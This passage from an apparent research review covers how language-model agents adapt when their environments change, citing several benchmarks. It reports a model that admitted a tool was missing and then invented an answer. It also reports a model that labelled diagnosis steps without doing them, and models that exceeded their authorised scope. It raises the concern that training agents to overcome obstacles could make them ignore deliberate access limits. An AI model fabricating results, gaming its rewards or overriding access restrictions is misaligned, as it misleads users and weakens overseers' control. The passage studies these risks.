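The last row shows the difference between noticing a problem and acting on it more clearly than AGNI does. The supervised version gave an answer without mentioning the error. The version trained by reinforcement learning acknowledged that the tool was unavailable and then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards designed as if every problem were solvable, so the model never learned that it could stop. That explanation is plausible, but a result from one seven-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about current systems.

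### Training on altered environments

Singh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train versions of another small model, Qwen3-8B, on terminal tasks. Two versions were trained only on ordinary tasks, one of them with ECHO, a method that also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. For the other versions, AGNI had altered half of the training tasks. The altered tasks were variants either of the ordinary tasks in the same training set or of different tasks. The table shows results on Endless Terminals tasks that none of the versions had trained on.

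| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Adaptation gap | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks with ECHO | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| Half altered, from different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| Half altered, from the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |

Ordinary training widened the gap from 29 to 46 points, but the model still kept a fifth of its success rate after a change, as it had before training (last column). It had become more skilled but no better or worse at adapting. Training on altered tasks brought the gap back to about its original size and raised the share kept to almost half.

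ECHO did nearly as well on changed tasks without training on any alterations. One possible explanation, which Singh and colleagues did not test, is that a model that has learned what the terminal normally prints can detect wrong output more easily, much as a robot can detect a change by comparing its predictions with its observations.

They also had the model label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Training with these labels raised success on changed tasks from 29.5% to 37.9%. Rewarding the labels directly worked less well. With one such reward, the model followed 88% of failures with a step labelled as diagnosis or revision, up from 32%, but it didn't always do the diagnosis it labelled, and its success rate fell to 25.1%.

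Lv and colleagues mixed disrupted runs into supervised training, so that 30% of the examples contained reworded tool names and descriptions, unexpected replies or fatal errors. Before this training, the model's accuracy was 45 points lower on the test in which a tool names its replacement than in the unchanged setting. Afterwards, it was 5 points lower. The share of impossible tasks that the model refused rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. The model mostly learned to handle the kinds of disruption it had seen, since training on fatal errors alone restored refusals but left accuracy 37 points lower on the replaced-tool test.

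Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of supervised training, including one in which files disappeared and returned partway through a run, but none made agents use planted solutions more often. Their results may differ from AGNI's because an agent can finish Engländer and colleagues' tasks while ignoring the planted file, but gets no reward in AGNI's training tasks until it deals with the change. AGNI produced both the training changes and the test changes, so its results are better evidence about new tasks than about new kinds of change. On TB-Lite, which comes from a different source, success on changed tasks rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

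### What newer models can do

GPT-5.5, the strongest model Singh and colleagues tested, dates from April 2026, and later models are far better at working out unfamiliar environments. ARC-AGI-3, a test launched in March 2026, puts an agent into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* gives GPT-5.5's score as 0.43%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, lists 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 in its *Results*, then 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November.

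GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on how it stored what it had learned. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its written notes, and 99.9% when the test software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. The notes recorded object positions and plan steps, so they were close to a belief base that a person could read. The higher-scoring setup keeps some of the agent's conclusions where testers cannot see them, which makes its assumptions harder to list.

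When GPT-6 Astra could run code, it wrote models of the games and a program that checked its predictions against what it observed. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) is therefore too sweeping when it argues that current language-model agents vary how they sample from a fixed distribution instead of updating a predictive model.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether an agent will give up a belief that used to be right. ARC-AGI-3 does not test this, because the agent knows from the start that it has to discover the rules. In *AdaExploreBench*, agents repeatedly chose one of four actions according to a hidden rule, and could learn it by testing cases they made up. Partway through, the rule changed without warning. One factor stopped mattering, another began to matter, and the effect of a third reversed. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice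 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9.

The agents knew every possible factor and the four kinds of rule in advance, so they had all the terms they needed to state the rule. Keeping the rule fixed raised the average score by 6.2 points, and letting agents keep the cases they had already answered raised it by 9.4. GPT-6 Sol gained almost nothing from a fixed rule, so its main difficulty was learning the rule. More testing did not guarantee a better result. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tried 113 cases on average and scored 52.9, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tried 88 and identified what had changed more accurately.

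A capable model can fail completely when its environment changes without notice. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, October 2026) had agents book clinic appointments and moved the session to another location after the agent had read the original one. Claude Opus 5, which had led ARC-AGI-3 in July, succeeded in none of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 2 when given a reminder to check and a link to the record, and in 15 when the confirmation page showed the current location. On insurance claims where a payment limit changed, the same model looked up the policy again without prompting and got all 10 right.

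Opus 5 can therefore recheck a fact, but it did not do so reliably across tasks. In the booking task, it treated a location it had read earlier as still current, like a planner built on the assumption that an open door stays open. A robot's designer can give such a belief an expiry time. The designer of a language-model agent can have the software display the current value just before any step that is hard to undo. Here, that worked much better than a reminder.

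### Obstacles that someone put there on purpose

AGNI counts restoring write access to /workspace as a successful adaptation. If an administrator had made the directory read-only to protect its contents, the same commands would be a violation, and the agent might see the same error message in both cases. Training an agent to overcome obstacles could therefore make it worse at respecting limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a September 2026 test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards it has in normal use, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This result suggests that more capable models do not necessarily overreach more, though the test does not show how either model would treat a read-only directory whose purpose was unclear.

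Singh and colleagues propose testing whether agents respect access boundaries. They acknowledge that their results cover recovery from single, curated changes in terminal tasks, and do not show that an agent can handle several changes at once, very long tasks or open-ended use. Every task is solvable by design, and the grader passes only completed work, so an agent that stopped to ask whether it was allowed to change the permissions would fail.
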